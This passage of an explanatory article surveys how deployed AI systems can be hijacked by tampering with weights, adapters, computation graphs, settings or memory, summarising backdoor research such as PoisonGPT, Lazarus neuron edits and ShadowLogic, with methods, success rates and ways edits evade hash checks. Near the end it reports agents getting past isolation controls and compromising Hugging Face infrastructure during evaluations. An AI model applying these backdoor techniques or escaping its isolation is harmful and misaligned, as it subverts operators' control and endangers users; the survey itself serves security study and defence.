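# Hijacking a deployed AI system by altering its model, settings or stored data

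## The parts of a deployed AI system and who can change them

Hijacking a deployed AI system means changing it without authority so that it serves a purpose its operator did not choose. The operator is whoever runs the system, such as a company that gives its staff an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Besides the model, the assistant has standing instructions that shape its answers, draws on the company's documents and notes from past conversations, and can act through other software. All of this runs on machines that the company owns or rents. Each part is stored as data that somebody has permission to change. Write access is the ability to change that data, however a person obtained it. An intruder with write access can alter the assistant without changing the name or interface its users see.

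The AI security guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, cover model weights and configuration settings, among other components. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output, and a large model has many billions of them. Engineers store them in a checkpoint, a file or set of files. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have their own number in a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 runs.

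Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of examples. It usually changes the weights slightly, and companies use it to teach a model a house style or a specialised task. It produces either a new checkpoint or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a model computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search software commonly compares two embeddings q and d by the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (|q||d|), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.

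### One question, from request to tool call

Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant, "Can I carry five days of leave into January, and if so, will you book the first week?"

The request goes first to an ordinary program called the host. *MemLineage* (2026), a paper on protecting what AI agents remember, describes an agent (an AI system that can act as well as answer) as a host process that runs a chat model in a loop, calling tools and consulting memory between turns. The host's code is stored on the company's servers or a cloud provider's. Developers change it through their normal release process, and the servers' administrators can change it directly. Because the host assembles all the text the model receives, whoever controls the host controls how the system handles the request from then on.

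The host begins that text with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives with every conversation. In this example, it might tell the assistant to answer only from company policy and not to show one employee's records to another. The system prompt is a page or two of plain text in a configuration file, a database or a vendor's web console, and both developers and product managers may edit it. Other settings specify the model, the allowed tools and the text template, which arranges instructions, documents and messages into a single sequence with markers showing who wrote each part. Together, these settings make up the configuration.

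Next the host searches the retrieval store, a database of documents cut into passages. It computes an embedding of the question, compares it with the embeddings in the store, and copies the closest few passages into the prompt, here perhaps three paragraphs of leave policy. An automatic job typically fills the store from shared drives and internal web pages, so everyone who can edit one of those pages can in effect write to the store. This is a far larger group than the developers. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) ranks the parties a system should trust from most to least as developer, operator, user and environment, which includes documents and the results that tools return. Chu argues that most agents nevertheless treat text from the environment as highly trustworthy.

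The host also reads agent memory, the notes the system saved from earlier sessions. A note might record that this employee works in the Lyon office, where French leave rules apply. In the design *MemLineage* describes, the host writes an entry when the user asks for one, and the agent also saves, without being asked, observations it rates as worth keeping. A recall step later picks a few entries for the next prompt. The operator usually owns the store, but users and the system itself routinely write to it.

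The prompt then goes to the model. The model's weights are stored in a checkpoint file, and when the model server starts, it copies them into the memory of a GPU, the kind of chip that does the arithmetic. The loaded copy may stay there for weeks and serves many users. Engineers and their release software write the stored file, but nobody normally has reason to rewrite the loaded copy. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024), Australia's cyber security agency, advised operators to limit access to the weights to a few privileged users under two-person control, so that nobody can act alone. Many companies never hold the weights. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, notes that an agent may reach a closed model through an access key or run an open one locally. Only the vendor's staff can change a closed model's weights, and the company using it controls only the setting that names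 the model.

The model returns its answer token by token. The host may filter the answer before showing it to the employee, and it writes a copy to a log. Only the host should be able to write to that log. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, which an intruder might otherwise edit.

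To book the leave, the model produces a structured request that names a function and its arguments, here the booking function and two dates. The host runs the function with credentials that the operator issued and adds the result to the prompt for the model's next run. A tool is code plus a written description that helps the model choose among tools. The company's developers maintain some tools, and outside publishers maintain others and may update them at any time. *MalTool* notes that a running tool does not normally see the user's prompt but inherits the agent's other privileges, including access to the files that hold the memory, the documents and the user's credentials. Someone who can change one tool may therefore be able to change several other parts of the system.

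Chu also offers a formal argument for guarding each part separately. If a control inspects only one layer of the system, such as incoming messages, and an attack lies entirely in another, such as an altered memory entry, the control receives the same input with or without the attack and is equally likely to raise an alarm. This conclusion depends heavily on its premises. An altered memory entry later appears as text in a prompt, so a filter that covered the whole prompt might catch it. Chu replies that most deployed controls do inspect a single layer. That makes the argument a good reason to check every part, but it doesn't prove that a check on one part can never expose tampering with another.

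### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers traditionally want a system to have confidentiality (outsiders can't learn its secrets), integrity (it is free of unauthorised change) and availability (it keeps running). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applies these properties to AI. It defines AI integrity as AI systems being "free from secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise their outputs or behaviour. The report explicitly covers weights, training data and the infrastructure for training and running models, and the definition extends naturally to a system prompt or a retrieval store.

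A thief who copies the checkpoint violates confidentiality, but the assistant still answers the leave question as it did before, because no number in the file has changed. A hijacker may take nothing, and the harm comes from what the assistant does afterwards. Protections against theft may therefore not stop a hijacker. For instance, a cap on outgoing traffic slows the theft of a file of hundreds of gigabytes but doesn't stop an intruder from adding one sentence to the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne think integrity has had far less attention than confidentiality or availability. Companies have a financial incentive to prevent outages, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for preventing changes to a model.

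Stealing a model can still help an attacker hijack it. NIST (2025) notes that being able to read a model's parameters helps even an attacker who cannot change them, because some of the stronger attacks require that knowledge. The attacker can also fine-tune the stolen copy, but needs write access to replace the deployed model with it. In a post, Banerjee calls this replacement a model swap attack and observes that it bypasses every safeguard on the training data.

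For models that classify or predict, NIST treats any deliberate interference that makes the system produce the attacker's preferred output as an integrity violation. This includes doctoring an input to an unaltered model. The IAPS definition, by contrast, requires a change to the system itself. It therefore excludes prompt injection, which steers a model by placing instructions in text it reads, unless the injection also alters the system.

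### How people obtain write access

- Through a software flaw, an outsider can run commands on the machine that holds a part of the system, with whatever permissions the flawed program has. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from several governments, warns that AI systems depend on numerous libraries and that even widely used ones can carry serious risks.
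- With stolen credentials, an intruder logs in as somebody, or something, that already has permission. Agents identify themselves to other services with secret keys, and the Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance says that organisations make these easy to steal by never changing them or by sharing one key among several agents.
- An insider has the access already and lacks only the authority. An engineer whose job includes editing the system prompt hijacks the assistant if she edits it to favour a friend's business. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives in particular, because they can often override security controls.
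- In a poisoned supply chain, the operator installs the altered part without knowing it, as a model, a library or a tool from outside, sometimes under a name that closely resembles a legitimate one.
- Another customer on the same hardware may find a gap in the separation between tenants. Cloud providers commonly divide one machine among several customers, and NCSC New Zealand lists these shared resources among the risks of using an outside provider.

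Annual breach figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which cover companies in general, give a rough sense of how common each route is. Its announcement of the latest results, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that 31% of breaches began with exploited software flaws, which were ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* puts credentials at 13%. Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, a share that overlaps with the other two. Misuse of privileges, the typical insider case, accounted for 3% in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), down from 7% a year earlier. These figures are for 2025 and count breaches that exposed data, so they measure failures of confidentiality. Insiders may well matter more for hijacking, since few people outside an AI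 company's staff can ordinarily write to its checkpoints.

### What a hijacker wants

The crudest aim is to change the answers that everyone gets. A hijacked staff assistant might recommend one pension provider to every employee who asks. Banerjee and Aarne, writing about political bias, regard this as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because the slant shows up in all contexts and evaluators can find it by asking about the topic repeatedly. But evaluators have to think of the topic first, and a bias toward one pension provider is a much less obvious thing to test for than a political one.

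A more careful hijacker changes the answers only for chosen people or topics. One way is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Banerjee describes a trade-off between reach and secrecy. A trigger that occurs in all American source code would affect a great many victims, but testers would probably come across it before release. An obscure variable name might go unnoticed for years, but it would affect only the few programs that contain it.

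The system may also take on a hidden second task. It still books leave and answers questions as before, while sending summaries of the conversations to an outside address or adding weaknesses to the code it writes for the engineering department. Banerjee and Aarne most fear a model that would pursue an attacker's interests across all kinds of situations without a trigger, which they call a secret loyalty. They judged that the models of the time were not yet capable of this.

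Sometimes the hijacker is after the system's permissions more than its answers. The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The attacker gains the agent's privileges and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every recorded action. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy.

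Sabotage differs from hijacking because the saboteur degrades or disables the system without giving it a new purpose. Someone who fills a checkpoint with random numbers, for example, breaks the assistant but gains no control over what it tells the staff. Banerjee and Aarne class this as an attack on integrity, since somebody has altered the model, while NCSC New Zealand calls it availability poisoning. The distinction is less clear when the failure is selective. A saboteur who makes a military drone fail only against vehicles with a certain marking has, in practice, made it serve the side that uses that marking.

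Experiments on these attacks also need to distinguish sabotage from hijacking. An experiment that reports only a fall in a model's accuracy has demonstrated sabotage. To demonstrate hijacking, it must show how often the altered system gives the output the attacker chose, and whether the system still does its ordinary work well enough to escape notice. The distinction also limits Banerjee and Aarne's argument that direct changes to weights are fairly easy to detect. Their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, are both sabotage, and they sharply raise the model's error compared with the records developers keep from training. A hijacker who wants to go unnoticed will try to keep that error where it was, and Banerjee suspects that some developers move too fast to check it at all.

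## Altering the stored model

An intruder who can write to a checkpoint can replace it, train it further, attach an adapter, edit some of its weights directly, or change the computation graph (the list of operations that software follows to combine the weights with the input). Researchers judge such changes mainly by how often the model gives the attacker's chosen output (the attack success rate) and how accurate the altered model is on ordinary inputs.

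### Replacing the model or training it further

The simplest method is to replace the whole model. The attacker overwrites the checkpoint file, or edits the setting that names it, and the server loads the new model the next time it starts. Staff would soon notice if the new assistant wrote in a different style or got the booking tool's format wrong, so a careful attacker starts with a copy of the operator's own model, or of the public model it was built on, and makes small changes. Most of the other methods are ways to prepare a good replacement.

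Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to alter a stored model. The attacker trains a copy of the model on a mixture of ordinary examples with their normal answers and examples that contain a trigger with the attacker's answer, until the weights fit both. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) used this method as a baseline. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model with about 494 million weights, on poisoned data to sort news articles into four categories. A trigger word at the end of an article then made the model answer "Sports" for all 1,710 test articles, none of which was about sport. Its accuracy on ordinary articles was 94.02%, against 94.79% for a cleanly trained copy. The two copies differed in 99.84% of their weights, but this hardly helps a defender because honest fine-tuning also changes nearly every weight.

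Fine-tuning can also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and so can several of the methods below.

Training can hide a whole second task in a model, as well as a single triggered answer. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) calls this "model hijacking" and applies it to image classifiers, which assign a picture to one label from a fixed list. The attacker pairs each label of the secret task with a label of the official one, such as "handwritten 7" with "truck", and slips pictures from the secret task into the training data under the paired labels. After the owner has trained the model, the attacker submits a picture of a digit and, if the model answers "truck", reads that as 7. Digits would look odd among photographs, so a separate network first redraws each one to resemble the ordinary pictures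 while keeping the features that identify the digit.

Salem and colleagues hid digit recognition in a classifier of small photographs. The hijacked model read more than 99% of the digits correctly and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on its official task. A classifier of celebrity faces hijacked in the same way lost no accuracy. Accuracy was lower on harder secret tasks, at 58.6% for recognising the small photographs and 73.7% for classifying the faces. The secret task also cannot have many more labels than the official one.

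The hypothetical attackers want to avoid paying for their own servers, or to frame the model's owner for running an illegal service. They never write to the weights and only need to add training data, which they can do whenever several parties contribute data to one model. An intruder who could already write to the checkpoint could train the model on the second task privately, and would need to disguise only the pictures submitted later.

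Salem and colleagues regarded a backdoor as the special case in which the secret task always has the same answer. Later attacks on language models have mostly been backdoors. A general chat model already does most tasks for anyone who asks, so an attacker gains less by hiding one in it.

### Adapters

The common form of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds a correction BA to a weight matrix W:

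W′ = W + BA.

If W is an m by n matrix, then B is m by r and A is r by n, where the rank r is a small number that the trainer chooses. The product BA is the same size as W, but r(m + n) numbers are enough to specify it. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × 8192 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16,777,216 in the matrix. Training adjusts only B and A. A full adapter covers many of the model's matrices but is still a small file compared with the checkpoint.

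Adapters suit a hijacker because operators already use them. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that cloud providers and public model libraries distribute adapters as compact add-ons, so an organisation can keep one base model and attach a different adapter for each task or client. An intruder who can write to the adapter folder, or to the setting that lists the adapters, can hijack the assistant without changing the base checkpoint.

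A separate file is also easy to inspect and remove (Tanveer, 2026, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*). The attacker can avoid this by computing W + BA once and saving the result as an ordinary checkpoint, which leaves no separate part and spreads the small correction over the whole matrix. Wang and colleagues also trained a poisoned adapter for their news classifier. The trigger worked every time, accuracy fell from 95.35% to 94.86%, and 96.66% of the weights differed from those of the clean version.

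### Editing a single fact

An attacker may have reason to avoid training. The security company Synacktiv argues that fine-tuning is expensive and can change a model's behaviour in general, when the attacker wants to add one rule and leave everything else alone. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that comes close to making this kind of isolated change for facts. They designed it to correct and study models, not to attack them.

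ROME treats a matrix W inside the model as a lookup table. When the model reads the name of a subject, its earlier layers produce a list of numbers k, the key. The product Wk is the value, which pushes the model toward particular facts about that subject. To change a fact, the editor finds a new value v that leads the model to the new answer, and then looks for a matrix W′ that turns k into v while disturbing other keys as little as possible. The solution is

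W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here C is the sum of the products kkᵀ over many keys that ordinary text produces, so it records which keys are common. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as required. The added term is a column times a row, so it has rank one and fits the adapter formula BA with r = 1.

A 2 by 2 example shows where the side effects come from. Suppose W is the matrix [2 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, and the key for "the first man on the moon" is k = (1, 0). The model's current value is Wk = (2, 0), representing Neil Armstrong, and the attacker wants v = (0, 3), representing Yuri Gagarin. The correction is v − Wk = (−2, 3).

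Suppose for now that C is the identity matrix, so that no key is more common than another. Then C⁻¹k = (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. The added matrix is [−2 0; 3 0], which gives W′ = [0 0; 3 1]. The key (1, 0) now produces (0, 3), as the attacker wanted, and the unrelated key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1). But the output for the key (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited key, changes from (2, 1) to (0, 4).

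If (1, 1) is common in ordinary text, the editor can preserve its output by building C from the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1). This gives C = [2 1; 1 1], whose inverse is [1 −1; −1 2]. Now C⁻¹k = (1, −1), the denominator is again 1, and the edited matrix is W′ = [0 2; 3 −2]. The key (1, 0) still produces (0, 3), and (1, 1) again produces its old value (2, 1). The damage has moved to (0, 1), which was not in the sample of text and now produces (2, −2) instead of (0, 1). Real matrices have thousands of dimensions, which gives an edit far more room to avoid common keys, but it can still change the output for rare ones, and a test that uses only common inputs will tend to miss the harm.

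In 2023, *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, demonstrated hijacking with ROME. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin argued from this that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. The result gives their argument only limited support, because one would not expect a test of toxic language to detect a false claim about the moon landing.

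Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name EleuterAI, a misspelling of EleutherAI. According to a news account in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose that the model had been tampered with. Hugging Face disabled the page after the two announced what they had done. Their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in publicizing the risk.

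Researchers later used fact editing to plant backdoors. BadEdit (Li and colleagues, 2024) treated a trigger as a subject and the attacker's chosen output as the "fact" about it. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such edits lose exact control over the wording as the output gets longer. This seriously limits attacks on agents, because a command with one wrong character usually fails.

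### Writing a backdoor into a few neurons

Zeng and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, solved this problem by giving each token of the attacker's text its own neuron. A feed-forward layer of a language model adds the following sum to the model's internal state:

a₁(h)d₁ + a₂(h)d₂ + … + a_N(h)d_N.

Here h is the state that enters the layer, d_n is a fixed list of numbers that neuron n contributes, and a_n(h) is how strongly that neuron fires. The last such layer of an eight-billion-parameter model has more than 12,000 neurons, and many have little effect on its output. In two models the researchers could switch off 128 of them with almost no effect on predictions. Their Lazarus attack gives a few of these dormant neurons a new firing condition and a new output. Each one fires only when the trigger is present and the text so far matches the attacker's, and then raises the probability of the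 next token of that text. Seven neurons are enough for seven tokens. Since a very short command can make an agent's host fetch and run a longer program, the agent's permissions limit the damage much more than the size of the edit does.

They also prove a conditional guarantee. Suppose that a flat boundary can separate the model's internal states at the attacker's tokens from one another and from its states on a collection of ordinary inputs. Then one neuron per token is enough for the edit, and the model's next-token probabilities on those ordinary inputs move by at most √(κ/2) + ε on average. This change is measured in total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the original and edited models give to any set of tokens. The quantity κ is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and here it measures how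 much the chosen neurons mattered before the edit. The attacker can make ε arbitrarily small. If κ is 0.001, the bound is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker collected in advance, so it has the same weakness as the 2 by 2 example.

Zeng and colleagues used 23 recorded agent sessions to edit seven neurons of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that operates a computer's command line. The edited model produced the attacker's text in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of more than 2,000 without it. The attack was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, where a six-neuron edit worked 51.0% of the time when fitted on 23 sessions and 83.7% when fitted on about 2,400. The attack also worked on Gemma-4-31B.

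The edited Qwen model did slightly worse at ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original completed 41 of 88, and two edited versions completed 37 each. With one attempt per task, the standard error of each score is about five percentage points, so the drop could be chance or a real loss that the test is too small to establish. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 57.5% for one edited version and to 60.4% for the other.

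The success rates measure how often the model predicts the attacker's text when it reads a recorded session, but a live agent must write the command in exactly the format its host accepts. Zeng and colleagues tested one edited version of Qwen3.6-27B in three agent programs. The edited model produced the complete command in 75% of cases in one program, 26% in another, and 40% in a third whose format had not appeared in the training data. An attacker who doesn't know the host's format is therefore much less likely to succeed than the success rates suggest.

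Tanveer tested a simpler procedure on many more models. It repeatedly finds the row of weights where a change would most increase the probability of the target text, then adjusts that row slightly. The 18 models ranged from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-4-31B. At the standard settings, eight of them produced a short marker word in full when they received the trigger. Three more did so after Tanveer used larger adjustments or a different trigger. Some of the failures were incomplete runs. Each test checked only one generated answer for the word, so the results show that the attack can work on some models but not how often it succeeds.

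The procedure gave its best result on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters. It took 332 seconds and changed about 5,600 parameters (0.0002%). On eight test prompts, the edited model's most probable next token always matched the original's, and the average KL divergence between the two models was 0.000015. For comparison, two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned identically except for the random seed had a divergence of 0.0566.

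Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed within the chosen drift limit of 0.01. The backdoor in Phi-4-mini worked, but the model's perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probability to ordinary text, went from 33 to 10,894. That model has lost most of its ability to predict normal language, and any user would notice, so the result is closer to sabotage with a trigger than to hijacking. Phi-2 failed when the target was a longer request in the form of a tool call, even after 10,000 steps. Tanveer tested both shorter and longer targets on ten models, and only GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B produced the longer one in full. Tanveer does not report drift for the last two, so these experiments do not show that any model can produce the tool call with only a small side effect.

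### Letting an AI do the editing

These methods need an attacker who understands how a language model works internally. Wang and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose AI could supply that understanding. They gave five AI systems the weights of a target model and a plain-English description of the backdoor to insert. The systems could inspect and change the weights, but they could not run the target model, compute gradients or see examples of its task.

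Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, with an attack success rate of 100% each time. It changed six numbers in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and accuracy stayed at 94.99%. In ResNet-18, a classifier of photographs, it changed 83,407 numbers and accuracy fell from 91.96% to 90.53%. In the fine-tuned Qwen news classifier, it changed 119,300 numbers, 0.02% of the total, and accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, a smaller loss than poisoned fine-tuning caused.

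The other four editors all succeeded on the digit network but failed on Qwen, where their success rates were between 0.88% and 3.45%. Two of them also substantially reduced Qwen's accuracy, to 80.73% and 75.52%. Smaller edits were not always less harmful. On ResNet-18, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the successful edit that changed the fewest numbers, 29,769, but it did the most harm, cutting accuracy to 69.47%.

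Wang and colleagues lack complete records of how many attempts each editor made, so their results show that such an edit is possible but not how often a request would succeed. The largest target model had half a billion parameters and only had to choose among four labels. Some evidence suggests that AI can help with larger models too. Zeng and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, discovered the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026, although they then spent months formalising and testing it.

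### Backdoors in a model's built-in memory

Some recent models use the last few tokens of the text to look up entries in a large table of learned numbers. Unlike the retrieval store or agent memory, this table is part of the model. For each entry e it looks up, the model adds approximately αMe to its internal state, where M is a learned matrix and α is a context-dependent gate between 0 and 1. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) retrained only these memory components.

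They began with a test model of 14.2 million parameters, small enough to examine each step. The backdoor fired on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and 0.1% of matching inputs without it. To confirm that the memory was responsible, they restored its original output at the trigger and left everything else altered, and the success rate fell to 0.08%. When they copied the altered memory's outputs into a clean model, the success rate returned to 96.6%. It was still 90.3% when they left the table unchanged and retrained only the parts that process its entries, so an operator who checks only the table would miss the change.

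They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They changed 32.8 million of these (0.019%) so that a nonsense phrase would make the model comply with harmful requests it normally refuses. With the phrase, the altered model complied with 47.8% of 115 test requests from one benchmark and 64.0% of 50 from another. Without it, the model complied with 0.9% and 0%. On 100 ordinary factual questions, one altered version answered 84 correctly and the original answered 87. The attack's success rates are well below those on the toy model, but an attacker who can repeat a request can still use a backdoor that works half the time.

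### Changing the computation graph

Some file formats, such as the widely used ONNX, store a model's computation graph together with its weights so that the same file runs on many kinds of hardware. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, kept the original weights and added operations to the graph that look for a trigger phrase in the input. When the phrase is present, the operations shift the model's internal state along a direction that separates requests it answers from requests it refuses, which makes the model much less likely to refuse.

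On a standard set of harmful requests, the altered Phi-3 mini complied with 62% and the altered Llama 3.2 3B with 70%, while the original models complied with none. The change added 1.2% to response time, or about 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond response. Schulz and colleagues describe the altered models' answers to ordinary requests as visually indistinguishable from the originals' but give no benchmark scores, so they offer less evidence on side effects than the studies above. A checksum of the weights alone misses this kind of change, so they recommend hashing the whole graph.

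Das (2026) combined new operations with new weights. In a November talk at a conference of OWASP, a software security nonprofit, Das presented a backdoor for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a Cisco model for security analysts. According to the talk's abstract, the model runs inside Splunk's AI assistant and Cisco XDR. The backdoor is a small extra layer between two of the model's existing blocks, and it activates only on a hidden phrase. Das calls it an adapter, but it adds a step to the computation, whereas LoRA corrects an existing matrix. Its weights take up 136 kilobytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the size of the model. At two bytes per number, that is about 68,000 numbers, close to the size of the rank-8 correction for a single matrix calculated earlier.

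According to the abstract, the adapter also passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison. This is surprising because an extra layer has to add bytes somewhere, so the comparison must either leave out the new layer or use a hash computed after the insertion. The abstract gives neither a success rate nor a measure of ordinary performance, so it is good evidence that a tiny insertion can work in a commercial model but no evidence of how well it works.

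### What later training does to an edit

Many operators fine-tune a model after downloading it, so an attacker who alters a public model needs the change to survive fine-tuning. An intruder who alters the deployed checkpoint doesn't face this problem until the next update.

Cheng and colleagues found that edited facts generally decay when a model is later fine-tuned, but by very different amounts. They edited facts in several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated data, and compared the results across 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. When they changed 1,000 facts in GPT-J with MEMIT, a successor of ROME that edits many facts at once, full fine-tuning only reduced the success rate from 99.10% to 98.74%. In Llama 2, the success rate of 1,000 edits made with a different method, AlphaEdit, fell from 93.23% to 24.36%. GPT-J is the model behind PoisonGPT, so fine-tuning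 might well have left PoisonGPT's false claim about the moon landing in place, although Cheng and colleagues did not test ROME itself.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), which did include ROME, found that facts edited into GPT-2 XL survived fine-tuning less well than facts learned in its original training. Even before fine-tuning, editing reduced the model's retention of its own facts from 100% to around 80%. The side effect reported for PoisonGPT was far smaller, at 0.1 points. This may be partly because PoisonGPT changed only one fact, but the figure also came from a toxicity benchmark, which is a much worse test of a fact edit than asking the model about other facts.

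Fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model leak its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated news task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that started without the backdoor, so an operator who checked only accuracy would see nothing wrong. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning.

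An attacker can plan for this. The same paper introduces P-Trojan, which chooses the trigger so that training on the ordinary task also reinforces the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) introduces a method with the same aim for coding agents, which uses an adapter to strengthen an existing backdoor before further training. It also cites the best-known result in this area, from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code remained active through safety training.

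Whether the newest attacks survive fine-tuning is largely unknown. Tanveer leaves the question for future work, and Wang and colleagues tested each model as the AI editor returned it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that AlphaEdit's changes are fragile because they occupy directions that ordinary inputs barely use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without hurting performance on its training data. Lazarus may be fragile for the same reason, since its dormant neuron also plays little part in processing ordinary inputs. But training adjusts a neuron's output in proportion to how strongly it fires, so a neuron that stays silent on the training data should receive almost no adjustment. Fine-tuning might still disable it indirectly, by changing the earlier layers that supply its input.

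There is better reason to expect graph changes to survive, since fine-tuning normally adjusts weights and leaves the list of operations alone. Schulz and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier work on an image model in which such a change persisted. Developers usually export a model to ONNX after they finish training it, so an altered ONNX model may seldom be fine-tuned in practice.

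Compression can also break an attacker's backdoor. Operators often round weights to eight or four bits each to save memory. Tanveer rounded the weights of three models with working backdoors, and none still produced the exact target, even at eight bits. The rounding was cruder than that of standard tools, and Tanveer had not designed the backdoors to withstand it.

### Large models

Larger models are not clearly harder to hijack, though there is little evidence on large models. The largest model in these studies is the 176-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In the Lazarus experiments, the 27-billion-parameter model was harder to hijack than the 8-billion one, but they also differed in their training and purpose, so size may not be the reason. Tanveer's procedure made no progress on Gemma-4-31B in 1,000 steps, while Lazarus worked on the same model. This suggests that a failure often reflects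 the method more than the model, and Tanveer warns against treating a failure as proof that a model is immune.

All of these are open models, which researchers can download and edit. None of the studies includes attacks on closed frontier models, such as those from Anthropic and OpenAI, because outsiders do not have the weights. There is no particular reason to think these models lack dormant neurons, but nobody outside the companies can check.

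### Who would have the access

Nearly all of this work assumes that the attacker already has write access. Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify the checkpoint before deployment but has no control over the agent's other software. Fogel and colleagues also assume that the operator's system accepts the altered files for loading. Wang and colleagues state that they examine what an AI can do once the weights are available, and do not claim that anyone could obtain them through a public chat interface. Tanveer names possible routes, including a malicious maintainer, a stolen publishing account and interception between a download mirror and the user, but does not demonstrate any of them. Schulz and colleagues also start with the model file already available. Das's abstract describes an altered version of Cisco's model but no way of getting it into Cisco's products.

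Of these projects, only PoisonGPT put an altered language model where strangers might install it, and it did so without write access to the original. Huynh and Hardouin noted that Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to EleutherAI's page. Their attack depended on a user mistyping or misreading a name, which they conceded is not difficult to defend against.

Zeng and colleagues cite a more worrying precedent in their introduction. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its own agents got past isolation controls and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure during internal security evaluations with some safeguards switched off. Zeng and colleagues mention this as an example of what agents can do, and they do not suggest that the agents altered any model. But many organisations download their checkpoints from Hugging Face, and an intruder who could write to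 its storage could tamper with the original models instead of uploading altered copies under lookalike names. For a model that a company develops in-house, Zeng and colleagues worry more about an employee who can write to the weights before release.

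## Altering the model while it runs in memory

A server reads the model's checkpoint file only when it starts, so the copy in memory can later differ from the file. An attacker who alters that copy can change every later answer, while the file and its hash (a short value computed from its contents) stay the same.

Besides the weights, the GPU's memory holds the code that multiplies the matrices, the tables that record which memory belongs to which program, and the intermediate results the model stores for each conversation. The model's answers depend on all of these, and researchers have tampered with each of them. Such changes disappear when the server restarts and loads a clean copy, so an operator can easily undo them but may have nothing left to examine.

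### One flipped bit

The smallest possible change is to a single bit. A standard way to store a weight in 16 bits uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F. The weight is then

w = ±2ᴱ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + F/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, E is 14 and F is 0, since 2⁻¹ = 0.5. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the first of these five bits gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead would give about 0.5005, which makes no practical difference.

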